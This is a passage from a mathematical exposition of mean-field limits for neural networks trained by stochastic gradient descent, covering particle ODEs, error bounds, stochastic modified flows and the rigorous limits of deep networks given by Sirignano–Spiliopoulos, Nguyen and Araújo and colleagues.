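$$\Delta_L = \hat y(x)-y,\qquad \Delta_{i-1}(k) = \varphi'\big(h_{i-1}(k)\big)\,\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}w_i(k,j)\,\Delta_i(j).$$

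Here $\Delta_i(j)$ measures how the error responds to a change in neuron $j$'s pre-activation, rescaled so that its size doesn't shrink with the width. The particle ODEs are then

$$\frac{dw_1(j)}{dt} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta_1(j)\,x\big],\qquad \frac{dw_i(k,j)}{dt} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta_i(j)\,\varphi(h_{i-1}(k))\big]\quad(i=2,\dots,L).$$

The signals and pre-activations depend on the example and on all the weights at time $t$. The expectation runs over the example only.

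The averaged update uses the average of the product of the lower neuron's output and the upper neuron's error signal, which can differ from the product of their averages. Suppose there are two equally likely examples. On the first, the lower neuron outputs 1 and the upper neuron's error signal is 2. On the second, the output is 0 and the signal is $-2$. The average signal is zero, so the product of the averages is also zero, but the average product is 1, so the weight falls at rate 1. The weight should fall because it affects the upper neuron only on the first example, where that neuron's pre-activation is too high.

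Each weight still has its own equation, so a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons has more than a million coupled equations. But the equations no longer involve randomly drawn examples, so the initial weights determine the whole path. Two SGD runs from the same initial weights, by contrast, differ if they draw different examples. Nguyen and Pham stress that the solution of the particle ODEs is still random, but only because the initial weights are. Removing that randomness requires taking the limit of large width.

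The average of the gradients on single examples is the gradient of the average error, so the drift $g$ is the gradient of the population loss times the width factor. Araújo and colleagues state this for their network with untrained outer layers: on average, each trained weight moves by $-\varepsilon N^2$ times the derivative of the population loss. The population loss therefore never rises along the solution of the particle ODEs, though a single SGD step can easily raise it. In the one-weight example, the population loss is lowest at $\theta=1$, but an SGD step from there moves the weight away by $\varepsilon$, whichever label is drawn.

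Both papers also allow the learning rate to vary during training. If the step at time $t=k\varepsilon$ is $\varepsilon\,\alpha(t)$, where $\alpha$ is a bounded function without sudden jumps, the right-hand sides are multiplied by $\alpha(t)$.

### What the argument needs

The calculation so far has a gap, because the Riemann sum evaluates the drift at the weights SGD visits, not at the weights on the solution of the particle ODEs.

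Araújo and colleagues bound the distance between SGD and the continuous equations much as the proof with imaginary twins does. They start both from the same initial weights and apply Grönwall's inequality. If the drift is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most a constant $C$ times the change in the weights, the final distance is at most the accumulated noise and discretization error times a factor of the form $e^{CT}$. For neurons that output a single number and step sizes below one, the distance is at most a constant times $\sqrt\varepsilon\,(1+u)$ with probability above $1-e^{-u^2}$. This distance is the average over the weights in a layer, taken for the layer where that average is largest.

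Their constant depends on the depth, the time horizon and the bounds on the network's functions, but not on the width. If it grew quickly with the width, wider networks would need smaller steps to stay near their particle ODEs. Nguyen and Pham use a stricter measure, which takes each weight's largest deviation over the whole training time before averaging. When the initial weights are bounded, their error bound also scales as $\sqrt\varepsilon$, with an extra factor that grows like the square root of the logarithm of the width.

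The theorems rely on three conditions, and each can fail in an instructive way.

When each step uses a fresh, independent example, the remainders have mean zero. Suppose instead that the labels in the one-weight example arrive sorted, with all the 2s in the first half of training and all the 0s in the second. The weight then ends near 0.477 instead of 0.632, however small the step size is. The remainders cancel only if the examples are well mixed over times much shorter than the training time.

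When updates are bounded and Lipschitz, no single example can push the weights far off course. Araújo and colleagues assume bounded labels and bounded activation functions with bounded, Lipschitz derivatives. This excludes ReLU, though they say they make the assumption for technical convenience and expect the results to extend with minor changes. In a fully connected network, Nguyen and Pham's conditions also require a bounded activation function. The derivative of the error with respect to the last pre-activation must be bounded too, which squared error satisfies only if something keeps the network's output bounded. Nguyen and Pham note that they can relax these conditions by making other assumptions.

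The fixed time horizon is harder to remove. Suppose a weight starts exactly at a balance point of the loss, and the average gradient pushes it away from that point at a speed equal to its distance. In the averaged equation, the weight stays there forever. Under SGD, noise of size $\sqrt\varepsilon$ soon moves it off the point, and the deviation grows like $\sqrt\varepsilon\,e^{t}$. The deviation reaches order one at about $t=\tfrac12\log(1/\varepsilon)$, which is 4.6 for $\varepsilon=0.0001$, or 46,000 steps. Shrinking the step size another hundredfold would only delay this until $t\approx6.9$. Averaging is accurate over any fixed training time once $\varepsilon$ is small enough, but a single $\varepsilon$ needn't work for all times.

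### Mini-batches, repeated data and added noise

In practice, SGD usually averages the gradient over a mini-batch of $B$ examples. This leaves $g$ unchanged and divides the variance of the remainder by $B$, so the accumulated noise falls to $\sqrt{\varepsilon T/B}$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $T=1$, the noise is about 0.0125 for batches of 64, compared with 0.1 for single examples. Doubling both the batch and the step size leaves the noise unchanged but doubles the error from discrete steps. The limiting equations don't depend on the batch size.

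At $\varepsilon=0.0001$ and one example per step, SGD has used all 60,000 MNIST images by $t=6$ and has to reuse them after that. The argument still holds if SGD draws each example at random, with replacement, from a fixed training set, with $\mathbb{E}$ now meaning the average over that set. *Stochastic Modified Flows, Mean-Field Limits and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Gess, Kassing and Konarovskyi, 2023) sets up SGD in this way. The drift is then the gradient of the training loss, so the limit describes how the network fits those particular examples, and not directly how it performs on new ones.

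Most training code instead shuffles the data and goes through all of it on each pass. The examples within a pass are then not independent, so the theorems as stated don't cover this case. But the dependence helps, because each example appears once per pass and the remainders would sum to zero over the pass if the weights stayed fixed. When a pass takes only a short stretch of training time, we should expect the same averaged equation, with less noise than under independent draws.

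Noise added deliberately to SGD can remain in the limit if it is large enough. The random part of an ordinary SGD step has size $\varepsilon$. Suppose we also add an independent random push of size $\sqrt\varepsilon$ to each weight at every step. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, 100 pushes of size 0.1 add up to about 1, and at $\varepsilon=0.0001$, 10,000 pushes of size 0.01 do too. The particle ODEs then become stochastic differential equations, and the continuity equation of a network with one hidden layer gains a diffusion term, like the one that describes how heat spreads. Mei and colleagues analyse a version of SGD with noise of this size. The perturbation in the theorem by Descours and colleagues is smaller, so it disappears from the limit.

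### Steps that don't shrink

Learning rates in practice are not infinitesimal, and Golikov keeps the step size $\varepsilon$ constant while the width goes to infinity. He takes a network with one hidden layer and computes the gradient on the whole training set at every step, which removes the sampling noise but leaves time discrete. Each step moves a neuron from $\theta$ to $\theta+\varepsilon\,v(\theta;\rho_k)$, where $v$ is the velocity from the continuity equation and $\rho_k$ is the population of neurons before the step. Golikov proves that for any fixed number of steps, the empirical measure and the output of the finite network converge to those of this discrete-time mean-field limit.

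The linear neurons of the first section show how discrete steps differ from continuous time. Over a time $\varepsilon$, the gap between the mean weight and its best value shrinks by a factor $e^{-s\varepsilon}$ in continuous time, while a discrete step multiplies it by $1-s\varepsilon$. For $s=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the factors are 0.905 and 0.9, close enough for most purposes. With the same $s$ and $\varepsilon=1.5$, they are 0.22 and $-0.5$, so the discrete steps overshoot and oscillate. Above $\varepsilon=2$ the discrete steps diverge, while the continuous equation still converges. A continuous-time limit therefore can't reproduce instabilities caused by too large a learning rate.

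Golikov tested how well different limits approximate a real network with 128 hidden neurons, trained on 1,000 images from two classes of CIFAR-10. He widened this network under the mean-field scaling, the $1/\sqrt n$ scaling of the kernel limit and an intermediate scaling. The mean-field version matched the original network's test loss best, except at small enough learning rates, where the kernel limit did better. The kernel limit keeps the random output of the untrained network, which the mean-field scaling sends to zero. This is a small experiment on one easy task, but it fits the theory, since weights move further at larger learning rates and the kernel limit leaves out the effect of both layers moving together.

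For deeper networks the discrete-time limit can fail. Golikov finds that with three or more hidden layers ($L\ge4$), initial weights of mean zero and a ReLU-type activation function, the output tends to zero at every step as the width grows, because the first gradient is too small to start training. He doesn't rule out a useful continuous-time limit, and he expects the problem to disappear for activation functions that aren't zero at zero, such as the sigmoid. It also disappears under RMSProp, a training method that divides each gradient by the root mean square of its recent values, so that even a tiny gradient produces a step of normal size. The problem is therefore due more to the initial weights than to the discrete steps.

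### Keeping the noise in the equation

Full-batch training has no sampling noise. If each step instead uses one random example and $\varepsilon$ stays fixed, the noise remains however wide the network is, because all neurons are updated with the same example. With linear neurons, each example shifts every weight by $-\varepsilon(m_kx_k-y_k)x_k$, where $m_k$ is the mean weight, regardless of the number of neurons. Averaging over neurons can't cancel a shift they all share, so only small steps or large batches can remove the noise.

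An alternative is to keep the noise and model it. The standard model is the stochastic modified equation, which Li, Tai and E introduced. For weights $\theta$ and loss $R$ it reads

$$d\theta_t = -\nabla\Big(R(\theta_t)+\frac{\varepsilon}{4}\,|\nabla R(\theta_t)|^2\Big)dt + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\;\Sigma(\theta_t)^{1/2}\,dB_t.$$

Here $B_t$ is Brownian motion, the continuous counterpart of a random walk, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the gradient on a random example. The extra term in the loss corrects for the discrete steps. In the one-weight example with $\varepsilon=0.01$, the average distance from the optimum after 100 steps is 0.3660. The corrected equation also gives 0.3660, and the uncorrected one gives 0.3679.

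Gess and colleagues identify two defects in this equation. The square root of $\Sigma$ can be irregular even when $\Sigma$ is smooth, which makes the equation hard to analyse. The equation also fails to describe how two sets of weights move when they train on the same examples, although it correctly describes the random path of a single set.

A weight $\theta$ whose gradient is either 0 or $2\theta$, with equal probability, illustrates both defects. The average gradient is $\theta$, the deviation from it is $\pm\theta$, and the variance is $\theta^2$, whose square root $|\theta|$ has a kink at zero. If one copy starts at 1 and another at $-1$, and both train on the same examples, SGD keeps them exact negatives of each other. The modified equation gives both copies the noise $\sqrt\varepsilon\,|\theta|\,dB_t$, which pushes them in the same direction while they are still near their starting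 points. The equation therefore gets the distribution of each copy right, but not their joint distribution.

Their remedy, the stochastic modified flow, attaches the noise to the examples. For a training set of $m$ equally likely examples, the noise term becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{m}}\;\sum_{j=1}^m G_j(\theta_t)\,dB^j_t,$$

where $G_j$ is the deviation of the gradient on example $j$ from the average gradient, and each example has its own independent Brownian motion $B^j$. No square root of a matrix appears. In the illustration, $G_j$ is $\theta$ or $-\theta$, so the two copies stay mirror images. Gess and colleagues prove that the flow matches SGD for any number of copies at once. Over a fixed training time, the averages of smooth functions of their weights differ by at most a constant times $\varepsilon^2$, provided that the loss on each example is smooth enough.

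Neurons in a wide network are in just this position, since they start from different weights and learn from the same examples. Gess and colleagues therefore extend the flow to networks with one hidden layer and squared error. Leaving out the small correction to the drift, a typical neuron follows

$$d\theta_t = v(\theta_t;\rho_t)\,dt + \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{m}}\;\sum_{j=1}^m G_j(\theta_t;\rho_t)\,dB^j_t,$$

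where every neuron shares the same Brownian motions, and $\rho_t$ is the distribution of neurons for one realization of that shared noise. The population therefore stays random even at infinite width, and if $\varepsilon$ goes to zero the equation reduces to the deterministic one of the first section. Gess and colleagues call this a fluctuating mean-field limit. When the network is wide enough, it reproduces the averages of smooth functions of the population with an error of order $\varepsilon^2$, against order $\varepsilon$ for the deterministic equation. These are averages over many training runs, so the theorem doesn't say that the equation follows any particular run that closely.

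Which description is more useful depends on the relative size of two kinds of noise. The random initial weights cause fluctuations of order $1/\sqrt n$, and the random examples cause fluctuations of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ if each step uses one example. With 10,000 neurons and $\varepsilon=0.01$, these are roughly 0.01 and 0.1, so widening the network would hardly bring it closer to the deterministic limit, but using a smaller step or a larger batch would.

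## Why a deep network needs more than one distribution over weights

Small steps average out the random examples at any width, but the resulting particle ODEs still have one equation per weight. To get rid of the individual weights, we have to let the width grow. With one hidden layer, it is enough to track the empirical measure over neurons, because it determines the output and the velocity of every neuron. The obvious generalisation to two hidden layers, one distribution over weights for each layer, fails even in a network with four hidden neurons.

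### Two matrices with the same entries

Networks A and B each have two hidden layers of two ReLU neurons and take the input $x=1$. Both first-layer weights are 1, so both neurons in the lower hidden layer output 1. Both last-layer weights are also 1. The four weights between the hidden layers are 3, 3, −1 and −1, and the networks differ only in which connections have which of these weights.

| | Network A | Network B |
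|---|---|---|
| Weights into upper neuron 1 | 3, 3 | 3, −1 |
| Weights into upper neuron 2 | −1, −1 | −1, 3 |
| Pre-activations of the upper neurons | 3, −1 | 1, 1 |
| Their outputs after ReLU | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Network output | 1.5 | 1 |

Layer by layer, the two networks have the same distribution of weights, yet their outputs differ.

The two networks also train differently. If the target is 1.5, network A has no error and its weights don't change. Network B has an error of −0.5, and under the particle ODEs each of its middle weights increases at a rate of 0.5. A middle weight of 3 therefore has velocity 0 in A and 0.5 in B, so no equation that computes velocities from the layers' weight distributions alone can be correct for both networks.

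Recording the outer weights at the two ends of each middle weight doesn't distinguish the networks, because in both of them half of the chains from input to output carry the weights (1, 3, 1) and half carry (1, −1, 1). Distributions over chains, or path measures, do work when the initial weights are independent. In that case, the middle weights entering each upper neuron of a wide network are a large random sample of 3s and −1s, so the neuron's pre-activation is close to 1, and an arrangement like network A almost never occurs.

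A distribution over single weights does not record which weights belong to the same neuron. We can relabel the lower neurons, or the upper ones, without changing the output, as long as every neuron keeps all its connections. Swapping two individual middle weights generally changes it. Nguyen and Pham describe this as several groups of symmetries with intertwined actions. With one hidden layer there is only one such group of symmetries, and each neuron has its own weights. In a deeper network, all the upper neurons take input from the same lower neurons, and all the lower neurons receive their error signals from the same upper ones.

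### Why the equations don't close

An evolution equation is closed if the evolving quantity determines its own rate of change. The continuity equation for one hidden layer is closed. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos looked for a closed description of a network with two hidden layers but found problems with each candidate.

One candidate distribution represents each lower neuron as a point that lists its input weights and all its connections to the upper layer. This description is complete, but the list gets longer as the upper layer gets wider, so there is no fixed space in which the distribution could converge.

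Another candidate is a distribution of distributions. To update a lower neuron, we need the connecting weight, pre-activation and last-layer weight of each upper neuron it feeds into. We can attach the distribution of these three numbers over the upper neurons to the lower neuron. For an upper neuron, we in turn need the distribution of the lower neurons that feed into it, each with its attached distribution. The network as a whole is then a distribution over upper neurons, which gives three nested levels of distributions.

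However, the innermost level contains the pre-activations of upper neurons, which change during training. To compute that change, we need the lower neurons that feed them, which adds a fourth level. These lower neurons also change, in a way that depends on the upper neurons they feed, and so on. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos write that they could not find a finite number of levels at which the equations close. They report a similar problem with a single average over all pairs of neurons, as networks A and B would lead us to expect.

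### Sending the widths to infinity one after another

They avoid the problem by taking the limits in turn, first holding the upper width $n_2$ fixed and letting the lower width $n_1$ go to infinity. If $n_2=500$, every lower neuron has 500 outgoing weights, and the lower layer affects the rest of the network only through 500 averages, the pre-activations of the upper neurons. The lower layer then behaves like a network with one hidden layer and 500 outputs, so the methods of the first section apply.

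Write $w$ for a lower neuron's input weights, $u_i$ for its connection to upper neuron $i$, and $c_i$ for the last-layer weight of upper neuron $i$. The $c_i$ don't belong to any lower neuron, so Sirignano and Spiliopoulos copy them into every neuron's list. For MNIST images, with 784 pixels, and $n_2=500$, each list has $784+2\times500=1{,}784$ entries. Let $\gamma_t$ be the limiting distribution of these lists at time $t$. For every smooth function $\chi$ of a list it satisfies

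$$\frac{d}{dt}\int\chi\,d\gamma_t = \mathbb{E}\Big[(y-\hat y_t(x))\int\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n_2}\varphi(Z_i)\,\partial_{c_i}\chi+\sum_{i=1}^{n_2}c_i\,\varphi'(Z_i)\,\varphi(w\cdot x)\,\partial_{u_i}\chi+\frac{1}{n_2}\sum_{i=1}^{n_2}c_i\,\varphi'(Z_i)\,u_i\;\varphi'(w\cdot x)\,x\cdot\nabla_w\chi\Big)d\gamma_t\Big],$$

$$Z_i(x)=\int u_i\,\varphi(w\cdot x)\,d\gamma_t,\qquad \hat y_t(x)=\frac{1}{n_2}\sum_{i=1}^{n_2}\Big(\int c_i\,d\gamma_t\Big)\varphi(Z_i(x)).$$

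This is the weak form of a continuity equation, like the one Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden derive for one hidden layer. The three sums describe how the last-layer, middle and first-layer weights move. The velocities are those of the particle ODEs, with integrals against $\gamma_t$ in place of averages over the lower neurons. One unit of time contains $n_1$ SGD steps, so the limit also averages over the data.

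The solution is still random. At time zero the $w$ and $u_i$ have smooth distributions, but the $c_i$ are $n_2$ particular numbers, drawn once for the whole network, so two networks with different draws have different limits.

To let $n_2$ grow as well, Sirignano and Spiliopoulos drop the measure and follow each weight as a function of its starting value. A lower neuron gets the label $w$, its initial input weights, and an upper neuron the label $c$, its initial last-layer weight. A connection between them with initial value $u$ has the label $(c,w,u)$. Let $C^c_t$, $W^w_t$ and $U^{c,w,u}_t$ be the values of the three kinds of weight at time $t$, where the superscripts are labels and not powers. If $\mu_c$, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the distributions of the initial last-layer, first-layer and middle weights, the limiting system is

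$$\frac{dC^c_t}{dt}=\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat y_t(x))\,\varphi(Z^c_t(x))\big],\qquad \frac{dW^w_t}{dt}=\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat y_t(x))\,V^w_t(x)\,\varphi'(W^w_t\cdot x)\,x\big],$$

$$\frac{dU^{c,w,u}_t}{dt}=\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat y_t(x))\,C^c_t\,\varphi'(Z^c_t(x))\,\varphi(W^w_t\cdot x)\big],$$

with initial values $c$, $w$ and $u$, and with

$$Z^c_t(x)=\iint U^{c,w,u}_t\,\varphi(W^w_t\cdot x)\,\mu_2(du)\,\mu_1(dw),$$

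$$V^w_t(x)=\int C^c_t\,\varphi'(Z^c_t(x))\Big(\int U^{c,w,u}_t\,\mu_2(du)\Big)\mu_c(dc),\qquad \hat y_t(x)=\int C^c_t\,\varphi(Z^c_t(x))\,\mu_c(dc).$$

$Z^c_t$ is the pre-activation of an upper neuron, and $V^w_t$ is the part of a lower neuron's error signal that comes from the layer above. The system is deterministic, does not involve the layer widths, and has exactly one solution.

One number $c$ can represent an upper neuron with infinitely many incoming weights because the initial weights are independent. Each upper neuron averages over infinitely many independent connections, so at time zero they all have the same pre-activation, the mean of $\mu_2$ multiplied by the average of $\varphi(w\cdot x)$. Only the last-layer weight can then distinguish one upper neuron from another.

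The velocity of $U^{c,w,u}_t$ doesn't depend on the initial value $u$, so all the connections between neurons with labels $c$ and $w$ shift by the same amount. This amount depends on $c$ and $w$, so after some training a middle weight is correlated with the outer weights at its ends. Araújo and colleagues stress that the neurons' weights therefore don't become independent in the limit, as they do with one hidden layer.

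Sirignano and Spiliopoulos prove that the output of the network converges to $\hat y_t(x)$ when first $n_1$ and then $n_2$ goes to infinity. They assume a bounded, twice differentiable $\varphi$, bounded data, and independent initial weights that are bounded and have continuous densities. For the second limit they also obtain a rate,

$$\sup_x\,\mathbb{E}\,\big|\hat y^{(n_2)}_t(x)-\hat y_t(x)\big|\le \frac{K}{\sqrt{n_2}},$$

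where $\hat y^{(n_2)}_t$ is the output with $n_1$ already infinite, and $K$ is a constant for a fixed stretch of training time. Making the upper layer four times as wide halves the bound. The error is what one would expect from replacing an integral over $\mu_c$ by an average over $n_2$ random draws, and Grönwall's inequality again controls the feedback.

The bound does not cover a network with $n_1=1{,}000$ and $n_2=500$, because it has no term for the finite width of the lower layer. Taking the limits in turn can also hide errors. Suppose the error contained a term $n_2/n_1$. It would vanish as $n_1$ grows with $n_2$ fixed, but in a network with equal widths it would be 1 at every size. Araújo and colleagues call taking the limits in turn less natural than letting all layers grow together, and Nguyen and Pham call it unnatural. Nguyen and Pham later proved a bound that essentially needs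 only the smallest width to be large. Their bound rules out a term of this kind, so the order of the limits seems to be only a proof technique.

The theorem is also about the network's output. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos leave open how to formulate a genuine mean-field limit in terms of the empirical distributions of the trained weights. For three hidden layers, they give the equations they expect and leave the proof to the reader. These equations label a neuron in the middle hidden layer by the initial value $v$ of one outgoing weight. But such a neuron has $n_3$ independent outgoing weights, and its error signal should average over all of them, so the dependence on $v$ looks like a mistake.

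### An upper neuron as a function of the lower neurons

Nguyen lets both widths grow together and describes the upper neurons differently. A lower neuron is still a point $w$, its list of input weights. An upper neuron $j$ is now a stochastic kernel $\nu_j(\cdot\,|\,w)$ (unrelated to the kernel of the kernel limit), which gives a probability distribution for the weight connecting it to a lower neuron with input weights $w$. The weight between upper neuron $j$ and lower neuron $i$ is modeled as a random draw from $\nu_j(\cdot\,|\,w_i)$. Suitable kernels can reproduce any matrix of middle weights, so this description does not restrict the network.

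Only the mean of each of these distributions turns out to matter,

$$f_j(w)=\int v\,\nu_j(dv\,|\,w).$$

Suppose that 1,000 lower neurons all have input weights very close to some $w$, and that upper neuron $j$ connects to half of them with weight 3 and to the other half with weight −1. Their combined contribution to the pre-activation is the same as if all the connections had weight 1, so $f_j(w)=1$. In a wide layer, the pre-activation of upper neuron $j$ is therefore

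$$h_2(j)=\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i=1}^{n_1}w_2(i,j)\,\varphi(w_i\cdot x)\approx\int f_j(w)\,\varphi(w\cdot x)\,\rho_1(dw),$$

where $\rho_1$ is the distribution of the lower neurons.

The error signal reaching a lower neuron is an average over the upper neurons, and each term contains the connecting weight $w_2(i,j)$. Here too, the mean $f_j(w_i)$ can replace the weight. A single connection contributes only $1/n_1$ of the upper neuron's pre-activation, so the weight's random deviation from the mean has almost no effect on the other factors in the term, and the deviations cancel across the $n_2$ upper neurons.

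An upper neuron is now a pair $(f,\beta)$ of a function and a last-layer weight, and the upper layer is a distribution $\rho_2$ over such pairs. This distinguishes networks A and B, whose lower neurons all have $w=1$. In network A, $\rho_2$ puts half its mass on functions with $f(1)=3$ and half on functions with $f(1)=-1$, while in network B it puts all its mass on functions with $f(1)=1$.

### The equations for two hidden layers

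The limit for $L=3$ consists of three sets of equations. The forward pass computes the output from $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$:

$$H_1(w;x)=w\cdot x,\qquad H_2(f;x)=\int f(w)\,\varphi(H_1(w;x))\,\rho_1(dw),$$

$$\hat y(x)=\int\beta\,\varphi(H_2(f;x))\,\rho_2(df,d\beta).$$

For the two small networks this gives $(3+0)/2=1.5$ and 1, which are the correct values. Each integral replaces an average over one hidden layer. Since $\rho_1$ appears inside the nonlinear function $\varphi$, the output is linear in $\rho_2$ but not in $\rho_1$.

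The backward pass computes the derivatives of the output, each rescaled by the width factors so that it stays of order one. The letter $D$ distinguishes them from the error signals $\Delta$ of the previous section, which also contain the error $\hat y-y$:

$$D_\beta(f;x)=\varphi(H_2(f;x)),\qquad D_{H_2}(\beta,f;x)=\beta\,\varphi'(H_2(f;x)),$$

$$D_{w_2}(\beta,f,w;x)=D_{H_2}(\beta,f;x)\,\varphi(H_1(w;x)),$$

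$$D_{H_1}(w;x)=\varphi'(H_1(w;x))\int f(w)\,D_{H_2}(\beta,f;x)\,\rho_2(df,d\beta),\qquad D_{w_1}(w;x)=D_{H_1}(w;x)\,x.$$

The last line contains the step that caused trouble for the nested distributions. For a lower neuron at $w$, this step requires the weight that each upper neuron gives it, which is found by evaluating every $f$ at $w$.

With squared error, the three velocities are

$$G_w(w)=-\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat y-y)D_{w_1}\big],\qquad G_f(\beta,f,w)=-\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat y-y)D_{w_2}\big],\qquad G_\beta(f)=-\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat y-y)D_\beta\big],$$

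and the neurons evolve according to

$$\frac{dw_t}{dt}=G_w(w_t),$$

$$\partial_t f_t(w)+\nabla f_t(w)\cdot G_w(w)=G_f(\beta_t,f_t,w)\quad\text{for every }w,$$

$$\frac{d\beta_t}{dt}=G_\beta(f_t).$$

At time zero, $w_0$ is drawn from a given $\rho_1^0$ and $(f_0,\beta_0)$ from a given $\rho_2^0$. At later times, the distributions are the laws of the solution itself, $\rho_1^t=\mathrm{Law}(w_t)$ and $\rho_2^t=\mathrm{Law}(f_t,\beta_t)$. The system is closed because all three velocities depend only on these two distributions and the neuron's own state. This is again a McKean-Vlasov problem, but with one representative neuron for each hidden layer instead of one for the whole network.

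### The transport term

The equations for $w$ and $\beta$ look familiar. The equation for $f$ has an extra term, $\nabla f_t(w)\cdot G_w(w)$, because $f_t$ is a function of the lower neurons' current positions, which change during training.

To derive it, Nguyen starts from a single connection. By the particle ODEs, the weight between lower neuron $i$ and upper neuron $j$ changes at the rate $G_f(\beta_j,f_j,w_i)$. This rate doesn't depend on the weight's own value, just as the velocity of $U^{c,w,u}_t$ doesn't depend on $u$. If the possible values of the weight are 3 and −1, and the rate is 0.5, then after a time of 0.1 they are 3.05 and −0.95. The whole distribution has shifted by 0.05 and so has its mean. It follows that the mean weight of lower neuron $i$, wherever that neuron happens to be, obeys

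$$\frac{d}{dt}\big[f_t(w_t)\big]=G_f.$$

The left-hand side changes because the function changes and because the point at which we evaluate it moves. By the chain rule, its time derivative is $\partial_tf_t(w_t)+\nabla f_t(w_t)\cdot\frac{dw_t}{dt}$. Substituting the neuron's velocity $G_w$ for $\frac{dw_t}{dt}$ gives the equation above.

Suppose each lower neuron has a single input weight, all of these weights move to the right at speed 1, and no connecting weight changes, so $G_f=0$. Let a neuron that starts at $w$ have connecting weight $f_0(w)=2w$. The neuron at $w=1$ then has a connecting weight of 2, and the neuron at $0.9$ has one of 1.8. By $t=0.1$ the first neuron has moved to $1.1$ and the second to $1$, and both have kept their connecting weights. So $f(1)$ has dropped from 2 to 1.8, although no connecting weight changed. In the same way, the temperature at a weather station can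 fall because the wind brings colder air, even if none of the air cools down. The equation gives the same rate of change, $\partial_tf=-\nabla f\cdot G_w=-2$.

The system of Sirignano and Spiliopoulos has no such term because their label for a lower neuron is its initial weight, which never moves. Otherwise the two systems agree wherever both apply. If the initial middle weights are independent of everything else, every upper neuron starts with the same constant function $f_0$, equal to the mean of $\mu_2$, and the upper neurons differ only in $\beta_0=c$. Following each lower neuron from its starting point $w$ then gives

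$$f_t(W^w_t)=\int U^{c,w,u}_t\,\mu_2(du),$$

and Nguyen's equations turn into theirs. In this case their theorem confirms the heuristic limit, at least when the widths go to infinity one after the other.

Nguyen's equations also cover initial weights that are not independent. The paper draws the lower neurons $w_i$ from $\rho_1^0$ and the pairs $(f_j,\beta_j)$ from $\rho_2^0$, then sets the middle weight to $w_2(i,j)=f_j(w_i)$. If, for instance, $f_j(w)=a_j\cdot w$ with a random vector $a_j$ for each upper neuron, the upper neurons compute different functions from the start. With independent initial weights, they all begin with the same pre-activation, which has serious consequences in deeper networks.

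### What the derivation leaves open

Nguyen cautions that the derivation is not rigorous. It assumes, without proof, that the symmetry argument and the law of large numbers from the case of one hidden layer also hold within each hidden layer throughout training.

The formal prediction is that, as both widths grow and the step size shrinks, the average over the data distribution of any smooth, bounded function of the label and the network's output converges in probability to its value in the limiting system. Nguyen expects the same to hold for test data from a different distribution. The paper supports the prediction with experiments on networks of several widths, but gives no error bound and doesn't prove that the limiting system has a solution. It explicitly leaves open which regularity conditions the argument needs and in what mathematical sense it holds.

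One missing condition is that $f$ must be smooth enough to have a gradient, because the transport term contains $\nabla f$. The derivation gives the equation for $f$ only at points where there are lower neurons. Nguyen extends it to all $w$, which doesn't affect the prediction because the forward and backward passes use $f$ only at those points.

A more serious difficulty is that $\rho_2$ is a probability distribution over functions. To define one properly, we have to say which functions are allowed and which sets of them have a probability, and the paper openly sets such questions aside. With more layers the spaces get stranger. A neuron in the third hidden layer reads neurons that are themselves functions, so its description is a function $g$ that assigns a mean connecting weight to every possible $f$, and its pre-activation is

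$$H_3(g;x)=\int g(f)\,\varphi(H_2(f;x))\,\rho_2(df),$$

here without offsets. The fourth hidden layer needs functions of such $g$, and so on. Unlike the nested distributions, this construction stops, with one level for each hidden layer. But the neurons below still move, so the equation for $g$ has its own transport term, and this one requires differentiating $g$ with respect to a function. Nguyen and Pham, who credit the stochastic kernels as an inspiration for one step of their own analysis, call the formalism technically cumbersome. Their remedy, the neuronal embedding, gives every neuron a fixed label, so that no transport term arises.

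## Two rigorous descriptions: paths of weights and labelled neurons

Nguyen derived the limit but did not prove it. Two groups then proved limits in which the widths of all hidden layers grow together. Araújo and colleagues follow chains of weights from the input to the output, which works when the initial weights are independent. Nguyen and Pham give every neuron a permanent label, which also works when the initial weights are correlated.

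### A path and its weights

Take a network with $L=5$, that is, four hidden layers, each of width $N$. Choosing one neuron $i_1,\dots,i_4$ from each hidden layer picks out a path, the list of weights

$$\Theta=\big(w_1(i_1),\;w_2(i_1,i_2),\;w_3(i_2,i_3),\;w_4(i_3,i_4),\;w_5(i_4)\big).$$

At $N=1{,}000$ the network has $10^{12}$ paths. A path measure is a probability distribution over such lists, and Araújo and colleagues describe the trained network by the distribution of a random path. They need whole paths because some weights remain correlated with a neighbour on the path, however wide the network is. To find out which ones, they count the paths that lead from a weight back to the input and on to the output. For $N=1{,}000$ the counts are:

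| Weight | Paths back to the input | Paths on to the output | In the limit, depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_2(i_1,i_2)$ | 1 | 1,000,000 | its own start and $w_1(i_1)$ |
| $w_3(i_2,i_3)$ | 1,000 | 1,000 | its own start |
| $w_4(i_3,i_4)$ | 1,000,000 | 1 | its own start and $w_5(i_4)$ |

A weight's velocity depends on the output of the neuron below it and the error signal of the neuron above it. For $w_3(i_2,i_3)$, the output is an average over 1,000 backward paths and the error signal is an average over 1,000 forward paths. If the initial weights are independent, both averages are nearly the same for all $i_2$ and $i_3$, so the weight's velocity hardly depends on any other particular weight.

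The neuron below $w_2(i_1,i_2)$, by contrast, computes $\varphi(w_1(i_1)\cdot x)$. Only one backward path leads from it to the input, so nothing averages out the effect of $w_1(i_1)$. Similarly, the error signal above $w_4(i_3,i_4)$ contains the last-layer weight $w_5(i_4)$ as a factor. Araújo and colleagues don't train the first and last layers, which stay at their random initial values.

Their theorems require at least three hidden layers ($L\ge4$). With two hidden layers, the middle weights are adjacent to both outer layers and depend on both, as in the equations of Sirignano and Spiliopoulos.

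### The equations for a typical path

Let $\mu_t$ be the distribution of $\Theta$ at time $t$. Write $\mu_t^{(i)}$ for the distribution of its $i$-th entry, $\mu_t^{(i,j)}$ for the joint distribution of two entries, and $\mu_t^{(i|j)}(\cdot\,|\,a_j)$ for the distribution of entry $i$ given that entry $j$ equals $a_j$. In the limit, the pre-activations of an ordinary network with $L=5$ are

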